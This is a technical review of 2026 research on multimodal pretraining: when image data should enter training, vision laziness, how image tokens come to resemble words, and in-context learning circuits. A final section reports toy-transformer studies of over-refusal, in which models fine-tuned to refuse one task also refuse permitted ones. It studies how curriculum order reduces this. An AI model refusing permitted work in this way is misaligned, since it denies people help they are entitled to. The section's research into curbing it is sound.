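One reason to add images early is that a language backbone that already predicts text well leaves little error from which to learn to use them. However, a model that already knows the language has less to learn when captions are introduced, which is a reason to wait. Experiments that vary the starting point are hard to interpret because a later start usually changes something else too. On a fixed token budget, the model sees either fewer images or the same number in a shorter stretch of training, possibly at a lower learning rate.

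### Five starting points

Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, trained a model that takes images as input and also generates them. Its backbone has 1.5 billion parameters, or 2.3 billion counting the separate feed-forward layers for images and text. Each run used 1 trillion tokens, of which the first 0 to 800 billion were text only. The remaining tokens were half text and half image–text data, and the image–text data was split evenly between captioning and image generation. A frozen, pretrained encoder supplied the image vectors, so "early" again refers only to when images enter the backbone's training.

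The longer the text-only phase, the worse the model became at answering general questions about images, reading text and charts in them, doing spatial tasks and generating images. Language scores rose slightly with a longer text-only phase but levelled off between 600 and 800 billion tokens.

The trouble is that the later runs also had much less image data:

| Text-only tokens first | Total text tokens | Total image–text tokens |
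|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| 200 billion | 600 billion | 400 billion |
| 400 billion | 700 billion | 300 billion |
| 600 billion | 800 billion | 200 billion |
| 800 billion | 900 billion | 100 billion |

A model trained on a fifth of the image data should do worse on images regardless of when it sees that data. The learning rate may have added to the difference. Han and colleagues used a cosine schedule, and if a single schedule covered the whole run, the learning rate averaged about 3% of its peak over the last 200 billion tokens. The experiment shows how much performance a developer loses by adding images only at the end of a fixed training budget, but not how much of that drop is due to timing.

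### The same number of images, earlier or later

In a larger test, Han and colleagues tried to hold the image data constant. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 13.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active per token, on 2 trillion tokens. One model was trained on images from the start. The other got no images until 60% of the way through training, then got them at a higher density.

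| Test | Images from the start | Images after 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 52.9% | 51.8% |
| General questions about images | 51.5% | 49.9% |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | 38.9% | 37.0% |
| Text and charts in images | 25.2% | 26.2% |
| Spatial and other vision-centred tasks | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Image generation (GenEval) | 0.467 | 0.471 |

The early-start model scores higher on most tests, but by small margins, and every experiment in the paper used one fixed random seed. The description of the control is also inconsistent, because half of the mixture, or 1 trillion tokens, was image–text data, but the last 40% of the run covers only 800 billion tokens. If the percentages refer to tokens, the late model must have had less image data after all.

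In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test with a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone. The runs differed only in when images entered pretraining. Each used the same compute, about as much as 220 billion tokens of text would need, and the same number of image–text examples, 10% of the total. After pretraining, every model had three passes of visual instruction tuning.

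| Images start | Share of image–text data from then on | 16 visual tests | Text and charts in images | Language tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the first update | 10% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 50.8% |
| at 25% of training | 13% | 35.0% | 19.4% | 52.0% |
| at 50% | 20% | 35.1% | 17.0% | 51.0% |
| at 75% | 40% | 34.4% | 17.2% | 50.8% |

In a separate run with similar compute, a model given only blank images scored 28.0% on the visual tests by using the questions alone. Introducing images from the first update raised the score about 14 points above that baseline, about twice the 7-point gain from introducing them at any later point.

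The learning rate cannot explain this. It stayed constant until the last 10% of training, so the run that introduced images 25% of the way through training had 13% of its image data during the decay, compared with 10% for the earliest start. The run that introduced images at 75% had 40% of its image data during the decay and scored about the same as the 25% run.

Waiting for a quarter of the run before adding images caused nearly all the drop in scores, and waiting longer caused almost no further drop. This is strange, because scores should have kept falling if the backbone gradually became less receptive to images. One possible factor is that the later runs attached an image encoder with random weights to a partly trained language model, whereas developers usually attach a trained encoder. But a trained encoder may not help. When Brown and colleagues added images to a language model that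 had already trained on 1 trillion tokens of text, an encoder trained from scratch did better than one they had pretrained on image–text pairs.

The two studies disagree about the size of the effect and, for text and charts, about its direction. The amount of image data may explain part of the disagreement. Brown and colleagues' models saw roughly 20 billion tokens of image data in pretraining, while the larger Meta models saw hundreds of billions, which gives a model that starts on images late more chance to catch up. Nobody has yet varied the amount of image data separately from when it is introduced.

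### Critical learning periods

The idea that a network may never learn something properly if it doesn't learn it early is older than vision-language models. Achille and others took it from biology, where a child whose cataracts are removed too late may never gain normal sight. In their 2019 experiments, blurring an image classifier's training images early in training did permanent damage. Turning the images upside down did no lasting harm, probably because it leaves edges and textures intact.

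Brown and colleagues' scores look like evidence of a critical period, since only the first quarter of training seems to matter. But they did not test an interruption of the same length later in training, the comparison that made the 2019 result convincing. Training a model with images at first, then without them for a quarter of the run, and then with them again would show whether the beginning is special. A text-only phase also differs from a blurred one, because the classifier trained on blurred images learned features it then had to unlearn, while a language model trained without images has learned no visual features. If anything does become hard to change, it is the way the backbone processes text.

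### One kind of data at a time

Han and colleagues also tested whether text and images need to train together. They split 1 trillion tokens into three stages, half for text, a quarter for captioning and a quarter for image generation, and tried all six orders. Some orders started with images, as children do, but none matched joint training on the visual tasks.

They then repeated the six runs with replay, drawing 12.5% of the data from kinds the model had already trained on. Scores rose slightly but stayed far below those of joint training. Forgetting is the obvious explanation for the low scores of orders that end with text, since the model sees few or no images for half of its training. It is a weaker explanation for an order that ends with captioning, which should leave visual understanding fresh. Han and colleagues conclude that the abilities have to develop together.

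These stages are more extreme than those developers use. Late fusion usually has a text phase followed by a mixture that tends to contain much more than 12.5% text. Brown and colleagues kept 70% text when they added images to a finished language model, following the earlier model DeepSeek-VL. The experiment is therefore good evidence against isolated stages, but it provides little evidence about a text phase followed by a well-mixed one.

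### Four measurements of "vision laziness"

Han and colleagues propose that a model with a long text-only phase comes to rely on its language prior and underuses its visual parameters, which they call vision laziness. To test for this, they took language models trained on 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text and then trained each on 200 billion tokens of half text and half image–text data, so that all five saw the same amount of image data. The image–text data was all captioning in one set of runs and all image generation in the other.

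The feed-forward layers for image tokens started from random weights in every run, so none of them had a head start. Han and colleagues measured four things:

- **Activations during training.** They recorded the length of the image layers' output vectors at every step and averaged it over 100,000 steps.
- **Marker tokens.** Two special tokens mark where an image begins and ends. The researchers measured the length of their embeddings, as a sign of how far the text side of the model had adapted to images.
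- **Activations in use.** They ran the trained model on real images and measured the image layers' output again, as ‖a‖/√n for an output a with n numbers, so that size does not depend on the number of tokens.
- **Attention to the image.** For captioning, they measured the share of attention that text tokens give to image tokens. For generation, they measured how much attention image tokens give to one another.

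All four numbers fell as the text-only phase grew longer. Since the researchers set the length of that phase and kept the image training the same, it is reasonable to conclude that more text training caused the drop, at least for this seed. However, the models' total training also varied, from 200 billion to 1 trillion tokens, so the trend could partly reflect how mature the backbone was.

The inference from smaller numbers to poorer vision rests on correlation. Han and colleagues report these internal measures for the five continuations, but not benchmark scores. They also did not change the measures directly, for example by scaling up the image layers' output or forcing more attention onto the image, to check whether the answers improved.

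Each measure also has a more harmless explanation. A layer with a small output can still contribute a lot of information. Text training improves the shared attention layers, and in another of the paper's experiments, adding text to a fixed amount of image data improved every visual ability tested. The image layers' outputs may be smaller because the rest of the network does more of the processing. Attention to the image could fall because a better language model needs the image less often to predict words such as "of" and "the".

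The marker tokens' embeddings may shrink simply because of weight decay. AdamW can keep shrinking them during text-only training, even though the tokens never occur in the data. With the paper's weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of, say, 0.0001, an embedding that gets no gradient would lose 98% of its length over 400,000 steps, the number needed for 800 billion tokens. This applies only if the weight decay covered the embedding table, and the continuation would restore some of the length.

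Vision laziness in captioning fits the theory of two competing inputs, because good predictions from text leave little error to train the image path. The generation runs are harder to explain this way, since the model has to predict the image itself, which a good language prior cannot do. Both sets of runs show the same four trends, which suggests that something besides language shortcuts is involved.

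### Better caption loss from a late start

A third study from 2026 found an advantage for adding images late, though only by one measure. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters with a pretrained image encoder. They fitted the loss on held-out captions or text with the formula

L = L₀ + A·D^(−α) ± B·ρ(R)·Φ

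The first two terms describe ordinary progress. D counts training tokens, with tokens of another kind weighted by more or less than one. For caption loss, a text token counts as only 0.013 of a caption token, so even a long text phase barely lowers that loss. For text loss, a caption token counts as 0.44 of a text token.

The last term describes what happens when the mixture changes. It is subtracted for caption loss and added for text loss. R is the share of captions after images enter, Φ grows from 0 towards 1 as the model adapts, and

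ρ(R) = kR / (kR + 1 − R)

where k measures how strongly captions pull against text. For text loss, k is about 0.1, so ρ is 0.08 when captions make up 45% of the data and 0.27 when they make up 78%.

If the total numbers of text and caption tokens are fixed, D is the same whenever the images enter. Timing then matters only through the last term. A late start packs the captions more densely, which raises R, lowers the caption loss and raises the text loss. Liew and colleagues checked this with 56 billion tokens per run. These are some of the results for their 1-billion-parameter model, with accuracy on two visual benchmarks, MME and GQA:

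| Images enter | Caption share from then on | Caption loss | Text loss | MME | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 45% | 0.966 | 3.026 | 70.6% | 41.3% |
| after 16,000 steps | 63% | 0.930 | 3.079 | 71.2% | 41.6% |
| after 24,000 steps | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 | 70.9% | 41.6% |
| after all the text | 100% | 0.871 | 5.854 | 68.4% | 42.1% |

Caption loss falls steadily as images are introduced later, but scores on the visual benchmarks barely change. Ending on pure maths had a similar effect, lowering the loss on maths but raising it on web text. A model that has just read billions of short web captions is good at their style, which is only part of understanding pictures. Liew and colleagues also suggest that answering questions about images needs both language and vision, so a loss in one may cancel out a gain in the other.

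The last row also shows the need for replay, since the model lost much of its language ability when the final phase had no text and far less when it had 22% text.

The late start's advantage in caption loss shrank from 0.159 for a 300-million-parameter model to 0.095 for a 1-billion-parameter one. The fitted law, which makes the advantage inversely proportional to the square root of model size, predicts 0.087 for the larger model. The late start's disadvantage in text loss hardly changed with size. Liew and colleagues therefore recommend early fusion for large models. They found no sign of the 7-point penalty for a late start that Brown and colleagues reported, but the two results do not contradict each other, because Brown and colleagues measured question answering after instruction tuning. Another difference is that Liew and colleagues used a pretrained encoder in every run.

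### What images cost the language model

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* tests a common worry about early fusion, that images take up training that would have improved the model's language, on models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Every run used 250 billion text tokens, and adding image–text data equal to 10%, 20% or 30% of the text left average scores on text benchmarks about the same.

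A mixed model needed an estimated 4.7%, 9.8% or 16.9% more total compute to reach the text loss of a text-only model. It would have needed 10%, 20% or 30% more, respectively, if the image–text data had been useless for language, so the data helped language enough to offset part of the compute it used.

The useful part seems to be the words that come with the images. In *More Than Seeing*, researchers trained matching pairs of models on the same documents, but replaced every image with blank padding for one of each pair. Loss on text-only data differed by at most 0.13%. On image–text data, the blank images raised the loss by 3.4% at the smallest compute budget and by 8.1% at the largest, about 24 times as big. Images therefore became more useful for predicting the accompanying text as training grew, without helping or harming language in general. (There were some gains on spatial problems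 described in words, such as navigation.)

Brown and colleagues compared models trained on both text and images with a text-only model. With equal amounts of text, the models that also trained on images scored 0.1 points lower on language tests at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.6 points lower at 4 billion. With equal compute, the text-only model scored 0.5 to 3.9 points higher, because images replaced about 30% of the other models' text.

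None of this compares early with late image data. The older *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compares "early fusion" with "late fusion", but these terms concern the model's design more than the timing of image data. Its late-fusion models have a separate image encoder and its early-fusion models don't. Early fusion consistently beat late fusion, by a margin that shrank with more compute. Brown and colleagues dispute this result. In their tests, models without an encoder needed about three times as much compute to answer visual questions equally well. They suspect that Shukor, Fini and colleagues set the encoder's learning rate too low, and that averaging several losses hid the early-fusion models' weakness in vision.

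### The case for adding images late

The best argument for late fusion is that the language model already exists. A company that has trained a text model on trillions of tokens can choose between adding images in a short extra phase and starting a new run. Experiments with a fixed total budget don't address this choice because they assume that the developer is starting from scratch.

In *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) studied a similar choice. They took checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model from various points in its 4.3 trillion tokens of text training. They trained each checkpoint on another 28 billion tokens, 10% of them captions, and then fine-tuned it on visual instructions. This image phase is less than 1% as long as the full text training.

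Keh and colleagues found that both visual and text scores improved with more prior text training, up to the checkpoint at 80%. Starting from the finished model was about 2% worse on average across six visual tasks. They did not fix the total budget, so this does not necessarily contradict the finding that images should come first. The 80% checkpoint was trained on four times as much text as the 20% one, which made it a better language model. The result shows that a stronger text model is a better starting point for a small amount of image data.

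The drop between 80% and 100% is more interesting for developers, but it may have little to do with images. At 80%, the learning rate was still about 0.001, and training continued from that value. By 100%, it had almost reached zero, so the researchers raised it to 0.003. Keh and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the drop. If it does, developers should keep a checkpoint from before the learning rate decays, whether or not they plan to add images.

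The data mixture in this phase also matters. Starting from the 80% checkpoint, 10–20% image data worked best, and using only image data lowered both visual and text scores. Replacing some of the captions with visual instructions during this phase made the fine-tuned model worse at visual tasks. Timing matters here too, because the same kind of data helped when it came after this phase.

Late fusion can also preserve a model's language ability, as long as text stays in the mixture. When Brown and colleagues extended their text model from 1 trillion tokens to the equivalent of 1.33 trillion, with 70% text, every version with images stayed within a point of a control that continued on text alone. Early fusion also loses little language ability when the amount of text is the same, so this isn't much of an advantage for late fusion. An and colleagues argue that joining separately trained parts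 limits how deeply images and text can interact. The 7-point gap at 1.7 billion parameters supports their argument, but the much smaller differences in the Meta and Liew experiments suggest that the limit is not always severe.

### What developers do now

Many recent models are trained on images during the training of the base model. *Youtu-VL 2.0* lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Muse Glimmer as examples, and Liew and colleagues add Mistral Large 4. Brown and colleagues report that the Kimi K2.5 developers found that images should enter before text pretraining ends.

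Models trained on images early in pretraining can still use an image encoder. Mistral Large 4 and Youtu-VL 2.0 both use a pretrained one. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling without an encoder, but its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has one with 292 million parameters.

Late fusion has not disappeared either, and research models such as the one in *LoopVL* still use it.

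## How visual information becomes usable inside a language model

At the start of late-fusion training, the backbone cannot use the projector's output, but by the end the model can describe a photograph. During training, image vectors begin to resemble word vectors and begin to affect the model's answers. These are distinct changes, and checkpoints show when each one starts.

### Reading an image patch as words

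One way to interpret an image token, the vector for one patch, is to find the words whose vectors are most similar to it. Earlier methods searched the language model's input embeddings or output matrix, which hold one vector per token regardless of context. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead compared image tokens with words in context. They ran about 3 million short image descriptions, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through the language model and stored vectors for the words at eight of its layers. For each image token, they looked up the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity.

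GPT-5 judged the matches from the five words and the photograph, which had a red box around the patch and its neighbours. A word counted if it named something inside the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture, and one such word out of five made the token "interpretable". This standard is generous, since a patch of sky can pass if one word names a building elsewhere in the picture. But most matches named something inside the box, and GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases.

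How many image tokens appear interpretable depends heavily on the choice of reference vectors. For OLMo-7B with a CLIP encoder, 72% of image tokens were interpretable on average across layers, compared with 34% when using the output matrix. Earlier reports that image tokens rarely correspond to words may therefore reflect the method more than the models.

### The first 12,000 steps

Krojer and colleagues retrained the OLMo and CLIP combination to find out when this resemblance appears. They froze both networks and trained only a three-layer projector on detailed captions, with eight examples per batch.

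| Step | Examples seen | Interpretable in the first two layers | In deeper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 13% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 67% | 17% |
| 6,000 | 48,000 | 75% | 75% |
| 12,000 | 96,000 | 71% | 71% |

The average of about 12% at step 100 is a rough baseline for accidental matches. The small drop at the end is probably noise, because the main experiments evaluated only 100 patches per layer.

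The paper suggests that alignment forms at the input and later propagates to deeper layers. But the backbone was frozen, so any change in the deeper layers' outputs had to come from the projector. At step 1,000, the projector's output already resembled words, but the resemblance disappeared as the backbone processed it. By step 6,000, the resemblance lasted through all the layers.

Vector length may explain the difference. In the finished models, image vectors were often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors, and long vectors change direction more slowly from layer to layer. If the projector's outputs grew longer during training, their resemblance to words would last into deeper layers. The paper does not report vector lengths at the checkpoints, so this explanation is a guess.

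The quick start fits the finding in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* that a little alignment data is enough. It also helps that the two networks have much in common before they are connected. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that separately trained vision and language models can be as similar to each other as the two halves of a model trained to match images with text, though they are much less similar than two models of the same modality. A projector with a single matrix gave almost the same share of interpretable tokens as the three-layer one.

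How interpretable image tokens become depends more on the training task than on the projector's design. When Krojer and colleagues trained the model only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, the share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 percentage points. The remaining interpretable tokens mostly matched a few generic words, such as "upper" and "background". Captioning requires specific words, so training on it makes image vectors resemble them.

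A model can have interpretable visual tokens and still write poor captions. Models using DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, had tokens about as interpretable as those of models using CLIP, but their captions scored 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for the CLIP models. Krojer and colleagues say they do not know whether the words they find influence the model's output. They tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable tokens to compare the damage, but considered the results too preliminary to publish in full.

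### Information from the image, the text or both

Partial information decomposition divides the information that an image and a text carry about an output into four parts: what only the image provides, what only the text provides, what either can provide without the other, and what appears only when the two are combined, which is called synergy.

Suppose an answer has two equally likely values, so that knowing it takes one bit of information. Depending on the dataset, that bit can come from different places:

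| Photographs | Questions | Source of the bit |
|---|---|---|
| a bus or a car | always "Is this a bus?" | image only |
| always the same grey wall | "Is snow white?" or "Is coal white?" | text only |
| a red bus or a blue bus | "What colour is this red bus?" or "What colour is this blue bus?", always matching the photograph | shared |
| a bus or a car | "Is this a bus?" or "Is this a car?", in every combination equally often | synergy |

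In the last row, the photograph alone leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, and so does the question alone. Together they settle the answer.

Let R be the shared information, U_I and U_T the parts unique to the image and the text, and S the synergy. With I for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, the four parts satisfy

I(image, text; answer) = R + U_I + U_T + S
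I(image; answer) = R + U_I
I(text; answer) = R + U_T

These are three equations with four unknowns, so the method needs another rule. It considers every possible dataset in which each input, taken separately, has the same relation to the answer as in the real data. Among these, it finds the one where the two inputs together carry the least information about the answer. S is the information they carry together in the real data minus that minimum. In the last row of the table, the answers could be random without changing either input's separate relation to the answer, so the minimum is zero and S is one bit.

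### LLaVA-1.5 at eight checkpoints

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied information decomposition to multiple-choice questions. They treated the model's own prediction as the output, so the method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. To find what the model would predict from text alone, they replaced the image vectors with random noise of the same average and spread. They replaced the text vectors in the same way to find what it would predict from the image alone. A small neural network then estimated the four parts of the decomposition.

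Xiu, Luo and Nakayama reproduced the training of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 models and saved four evenly spaced checkpoints in each of the two stages. During projector alignment, all four parts stayed close to zero. During visual instruction tuning, synergy rose more than the other parts in the 7-billion-parameter model and became the largest, while information unique to the text rose most in the 13-billion-parameter model. They conclude that the model learns to combine images and text mainly during instruction tuning.

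That conclusion is too broad, because Krojer and colleagues' models wrote reasonable captions after projector training alone, which required using the image. The flat line in the first stage more likely means that the model could not yet use the image to pick an option. It may also be partly an artefact of the method, which replaces a model's prediction with equal probabilities for every option if the listed options have a combined score below 0.3. Equal probabilities carry no information, so a model that responds with a caption instead of a letter would show no synergy, however closely its caption followed the image. Xiu and colleagues found that changing this threshold made little difference for four finished models, but they don't report testing this on the early checkpoints.

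The difference between the two sizes is also weak evidence, since it comes from one run of each. The difference could be a form of vision laziness, but finished models from five other families show no consistent trend. On general visual questions, the share of information unique to the text was lower in the larger model in six of 10 comparisons with a smaller one.

The synergy measure has better support. Across 26 fully trained models, those with more synergy tended to lose more accuracy when the researchers removed the image. The rank correlation was 0.81 on MMBench's general questions and 0.40 on medical questions, where models relied more on the text.

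### Learning from examples in two modalities

A vision-language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, such as a few labelled photographs followed by an unlabelled one. Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, studied how this ability develops in toy transformers with two layers. Most of the experiments used random vectors in place of words and pictures. Each "modality" was a set of artificial classes, and each class was a cluster of these vectors. A prompt contained eight labelled pairs of vectors, one from each modality, followed by an unlabelled pair.

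Huang and colleagues first trained the transformer on one modality, which stood in for text. This modality had 8,192 classes, so memorising them was inefficient, and the model instead learned to find the matching example and copy its label. It did this with previous-token and induction heads like those in text models. The researchers then added the second modality through a projector and continued training. Accuracy on new classes and rearranged labels reached about 97%, even though the second modality had only 256 classes.

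Learning the second modality required far less varied data because the copying circuit already existed. During this stage, the previous-token head hardly changed, while the induction head attended more to the correct label as accuracy rose. Both heads were necessary, since disabling the previous-token head cut accuracy to 20% and disabling the induction head cut it to 6%. Larger transformers needed more varied data to learn copying from one modality but less varied data to extend it to the second, presumably because they no longer used the extra capacity to memorise.

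Joint training from scratch reversed the asymmetry, so that variety in the second modality mattered more. The table gives accuracy for prompts with two classes and four examples of each:

| Classes in second modality | 2,048 in first | 4,096 in first | 8,192 in first | 16,384 in first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 59% | 57% | 56% | 56% |
| 4,096 | 57% | 58% | 59% | 56% |
| 8,192 | 88% | 95% | 88% | 96% |
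| 16,384 | 89% | 87% | 58% | 88% |

Picking one of the two labels in the prompt at random would score 50%, so the top two rows show little learning from context. The model usually succeeded when the second modality had 8,192 or more classes, regardless of how many the first had. The pattern is much less clear in prompts where all eight examples came from different classes, with accuracy staying between 25% and 31%.

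Huang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the prompt's layout. Each label came directly after the vector from the second modality, so a previous-token head could most easily link those two. The layout was the same in the two-stage runs, so pretraining on the first modality had outweighed it there. This is good evidence that the training schedule matters. Swapping the positions of the two modalities in the jointly trained models would show whether position decides which modality the circuit relies on, but the researchers did not do this.

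They also repeated the two-stage experiment with real images as the second modality. On Mini-ImageNet, a small set of photographs, 16 classes gave an accuracy of about 58%. They take this as a sign that the asymmetry holds for natural images, but it is barely above 50%, with prompts that again had four examples per class. Results on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, were closer to those on artificial data, and 256 classes were again enough for high accuracy.

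### Disabling heads in Qwen2.5-VL

To check the toy results on a practical model, Huang and colleagues looked for the same circuit in Qwen2.5-VL 3B. They ranked its 576 attention heads by how strongly each behaved like a previous-token head or an induction head, then did the same for the text-only model it was built from. Four of the vision-language model's top five previous-token heads were in the text model's top ten. If the rankings were unrelated, fewer than 0.1 would be expected there on average. Multimodal training had therefore kept much of the text model's copying circuit.

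They then disabled heads while the model assigned one of two labels to an image, using labelled images in the prompt:

| Heads disabled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 74% |
| top five previous-token heads | 65% |
| top five induction heads | 58% |
| both groups | 56% |
| random guessing | 50% |

The test had only 50 questions, so each score has a standard error of 6 to 7 points. The 16-point drop from disabling induction heads is more convincing than the 9-point drop from disabling previous-token heads. The experiment had no control that disabled the same number of other heads, so some of the drop in scores may come from general damage to the model. In a separate test, fine-tuning on the same task strengthened the induction heads as accuracy rose and left the previous-token heads almost unchanged, as in the toy models.

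### Why image and text tokens stay apart

Even in a trained vision-language model, image and text tokens behave differently inside the backbone. This is separate from the modality gap in CLIP, which lies between the outputs of two encoders. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, propose that the tokens behave differently because image tokens carry more meaning when they enter. A word enters as a fixed embedding, the same in every sentence, and the backbone has to work out its meaning from context, while an image patch has already been through an image encoder. On this account, early layers mostly process text and leave the image tokens alone, and the model retrieves information from the image tokens in layers near the end.

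Krojer and colleagues provide the best evidence for the first part of this account. In all 15 of their models, image tokens at the input were closest to text vectors from later layers of the backbone, often layer 8 or 16, rather than those from the first layer. They call this the "Mid-Layer Leap". The projector apparently learns to produce vectors like those the backbone computes for words in context.

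Shanbhag and colleagues tested the rest of the account on fully trained models, mainly PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers. They copied activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured how much the output probabilities changed, where 0 means no change. The change was 0.20 when they copied the image tokens' activations and 34.23 when they copied the text tokens'. Results were similar for Qwen2-VL 2B and PaliGemma2 10B. The researchers conclude that image tokens hardly change as they pass through the backbone.

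This comparison is unfair to text because the text tokens include the last prompt position, where the model predicts its answer. Overwriting that position near the end discards most of the computation. Image tokens can affect the answer only if later positions attend to them, and few layers remain for that to happen. A small effect may therefore mean that the model has already finished using the image tokens. Copying their early activations into the middle layers had a larger effect, 0.89, which fits this explanation better than the idea that the model retrieves image information late.

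Other measurements also suggest that image tokens can change a lot. In Qwen2-VL 7B, Krojer and colleagues found that the similarity between an image token and its own input vector fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the layers. In their models with a frozen backbone, the similarity often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers. The stability of image tokens may thus depend on whether training updates the backbone, as well as on how much meaning the tokens carry at the start.

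In another test, Shanbhag and colleagues replaced eight image tokens in each picture with the vectors of words from its caption, matched by similarity. The model then attended more to those positions, which the researchers attribute to words needing more processing. But the backbone had already learned to attend to word vectors during text pretraining, and the swap may also change a vector's length. The test therefore shows that the kind of token affects attention, but not that density of meaning is the cause.

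Attention per token can also be misleading. A text token in PaliGemma-3B typically received several times as much attention as an image token, but the image had 1,024 tokens and the question only a few, so the image as a whole may have received more. When Shanbhag and colleagues suppressed the 20 heads that attended most to images, the share of captions that an AI judge rated accurate fell from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions about images stayed at 68%.

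Most of these tests used 100 to 200 images, often with the same question about counting objects. The study includes no training checkpoints. It also did not retrain a model with less dense image tokens, which would directly test its explanation.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), researchers adjusted an image until its internal representation matched that of a word such as "Jupiter", then checked whether the image looked like Jupiter. For many concepts, this worked from the first layer. This finding and the late-retrieval account could both be correct, since an image token can resemble the right word at layer 1 long before the position that produces the answer attends to it.

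Many models handle the same content worse as an image than as text, although separate processing does not necessarily mean poor results. *TokenSwap* (2026) measured this gap by replacing words in questions with pictures of what they name. Accuracy fell by 4.2% for Gemini-3-Flash, the best model tested, and by up to 47.4% for weaker ones such as InternVL2-8B. Models trained to reason at length lost less accuracy than others, and changing the prompt did not help.

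## How training order changes refusals, safety and other behaviour

Two models with the same test scores after pretraining can respond differently to further training. This matters for refusals because developers usually teach them by fine-tuning a pretrained model to decline certain requests. The fine-tuned model often refuses harmless requests too, which is called over-refusal. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the order of the pretraining data affects over-refusal.

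### Copying the first symbol or the last

Each prompt in the main experiment has four five-symbol strings, each followed by an answer, and a fifth string without an answer. In some prompts the answer is always the first symbol of the string, and in others it is always the last. For example, if "k" comes after "kqzbn" and "f" after "fhdsi", the answer for "jaegm" is "j". If the answers had been "n" and "i", it would be "m". Nothing else in the prompt indicates which rule applies.

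The researchers trained two-layer transformers on 20,000 such prompts for 120 passes. In the imbalanced curriculum, 90% of the prompts were copy-last and 10% copy-first for the first 10 passes. The mix then shifted steadily to 50:50 by pass 90 and stayed there. The balanced condition used a 50:50 mix throughout.

With the imbalanced curriculum, all 100 random seeds reached at least 90% accuracy on new prompts for both tasks, compared with 22 of 100 in the balanced condition. The other 78 balanced runs kept improving on the training prompts but still guessed between the first and last symbol on new ones. Balanced training worked consistently with some other settings, so the 22% success rate is specific to this setup.

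The imbalance may work as it does in a two-layer linear network, which learns the more frequent of two similar patterns first. When Bruijns and colleagues kept the mixture at 15:85 or 85:15 for the whole run, every model learned both tasks, though more slowly, and over-refusal was also lower. A developer may therefore not need to impose an order, because making one task more common can be enough for the model to learn it first.

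### Refusing one task and not the other

The researchers then fine-tuned the successful models to output a special refusal token for one of the two tasks. The other task made up 10% of the prompts and kept its normal answers. Models trained with the imbalanced curriculum rarely refused the permitted task at any point. The 22 balanced models often refused it early in fine-tuning, but their accuracy on it had largely recovered by the end.

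To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues took the model before any refusal training and replaced the second layer's attention output with its average over all test prompts, so that the output carried no information about the current prompt.

| Accuracy without second-layer attention | Copy-first | Copy-last |
|---|---|---|
| imbalanced curriculum | 2.06% | 99.1% |
| balanced condition | 51.9% | 42.9% |

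The 2.06% is almost exactly what a model would score by always copying the last symbol, since the first and last symbols match by chance in one string out of 50. The imbalanced models therefore seem to default to the task that dominated early training and to use second-layer attention to override that default. The balanced models scored near half on both tasks, as if they still output either the first or last symbol but no longer selected it according to the task.

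To trace the routes more directly, the researchers also ran prompts whose example answers followed the wrong rule, then restored one internal part at a time from a run with the right answers. The table shows the share of the lost accuracy that each restoration recovered.

| Restored part of the second layer | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last |
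|---|---|---|---|---|
| attention keys | 81% | 39% | 99.8% | 99% |
| feed-forward input | 55% | 89% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The balanced models use a single route for both tasks, while the imbalanced models rely mainly on different routes for the two tasks, though these overlap and vary a lot between seeds. Refusal training then built on the existing routes. This would explain why learning to refuse one task disturbed the other in balanced models, where both tasks share a route.

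Some balanced models also developed specialised parts, and they too over-refused less, which suggests that the circuit matters more than the curriculum that produced it. But specialisation explained about half of the variation in peak over-refusal in two-layer networks (correlation −0.70) and only 4% in four-layer ones (−0.21).

These transformers are very small. The two-layer ones have roughly 400,000 parameters and only two tasks to distinguish, while a large language model has a huge number of overlapping tasks. The correlation was weaker with just two more layers, so the result may not hold at practical scale.

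### Rules in an invented language

The copying experiment does not separate the effect of order from that of amount, because about two-thirds of all the prompts in the imbalanced curriculum were copy-last. A second experiment in the same paper does separate them. Its sentences describe a person by five features, such as name, job and pet, and five rules restrict the combinations. For example, anyone named Bob might have to be a builder. The researchers trained four-layer transformers on sentences of which 40%, on average, broke a rule in both conditions. This share stayed constant in the balanced condition and rose from 5% to 80% in the imbalanced one. Both groups then had the same fine-tuning on sentences that broke no rules.

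After fine-tuning, both groups wrote almost only correct sentences when generating freely, with a negligible difference between them. But when the researchers gave the models prompts that triggered a rule, such as "This person is named Bob and works as a", the models that had started with mostly correct sentences assigned a lower probability to a wrong job.

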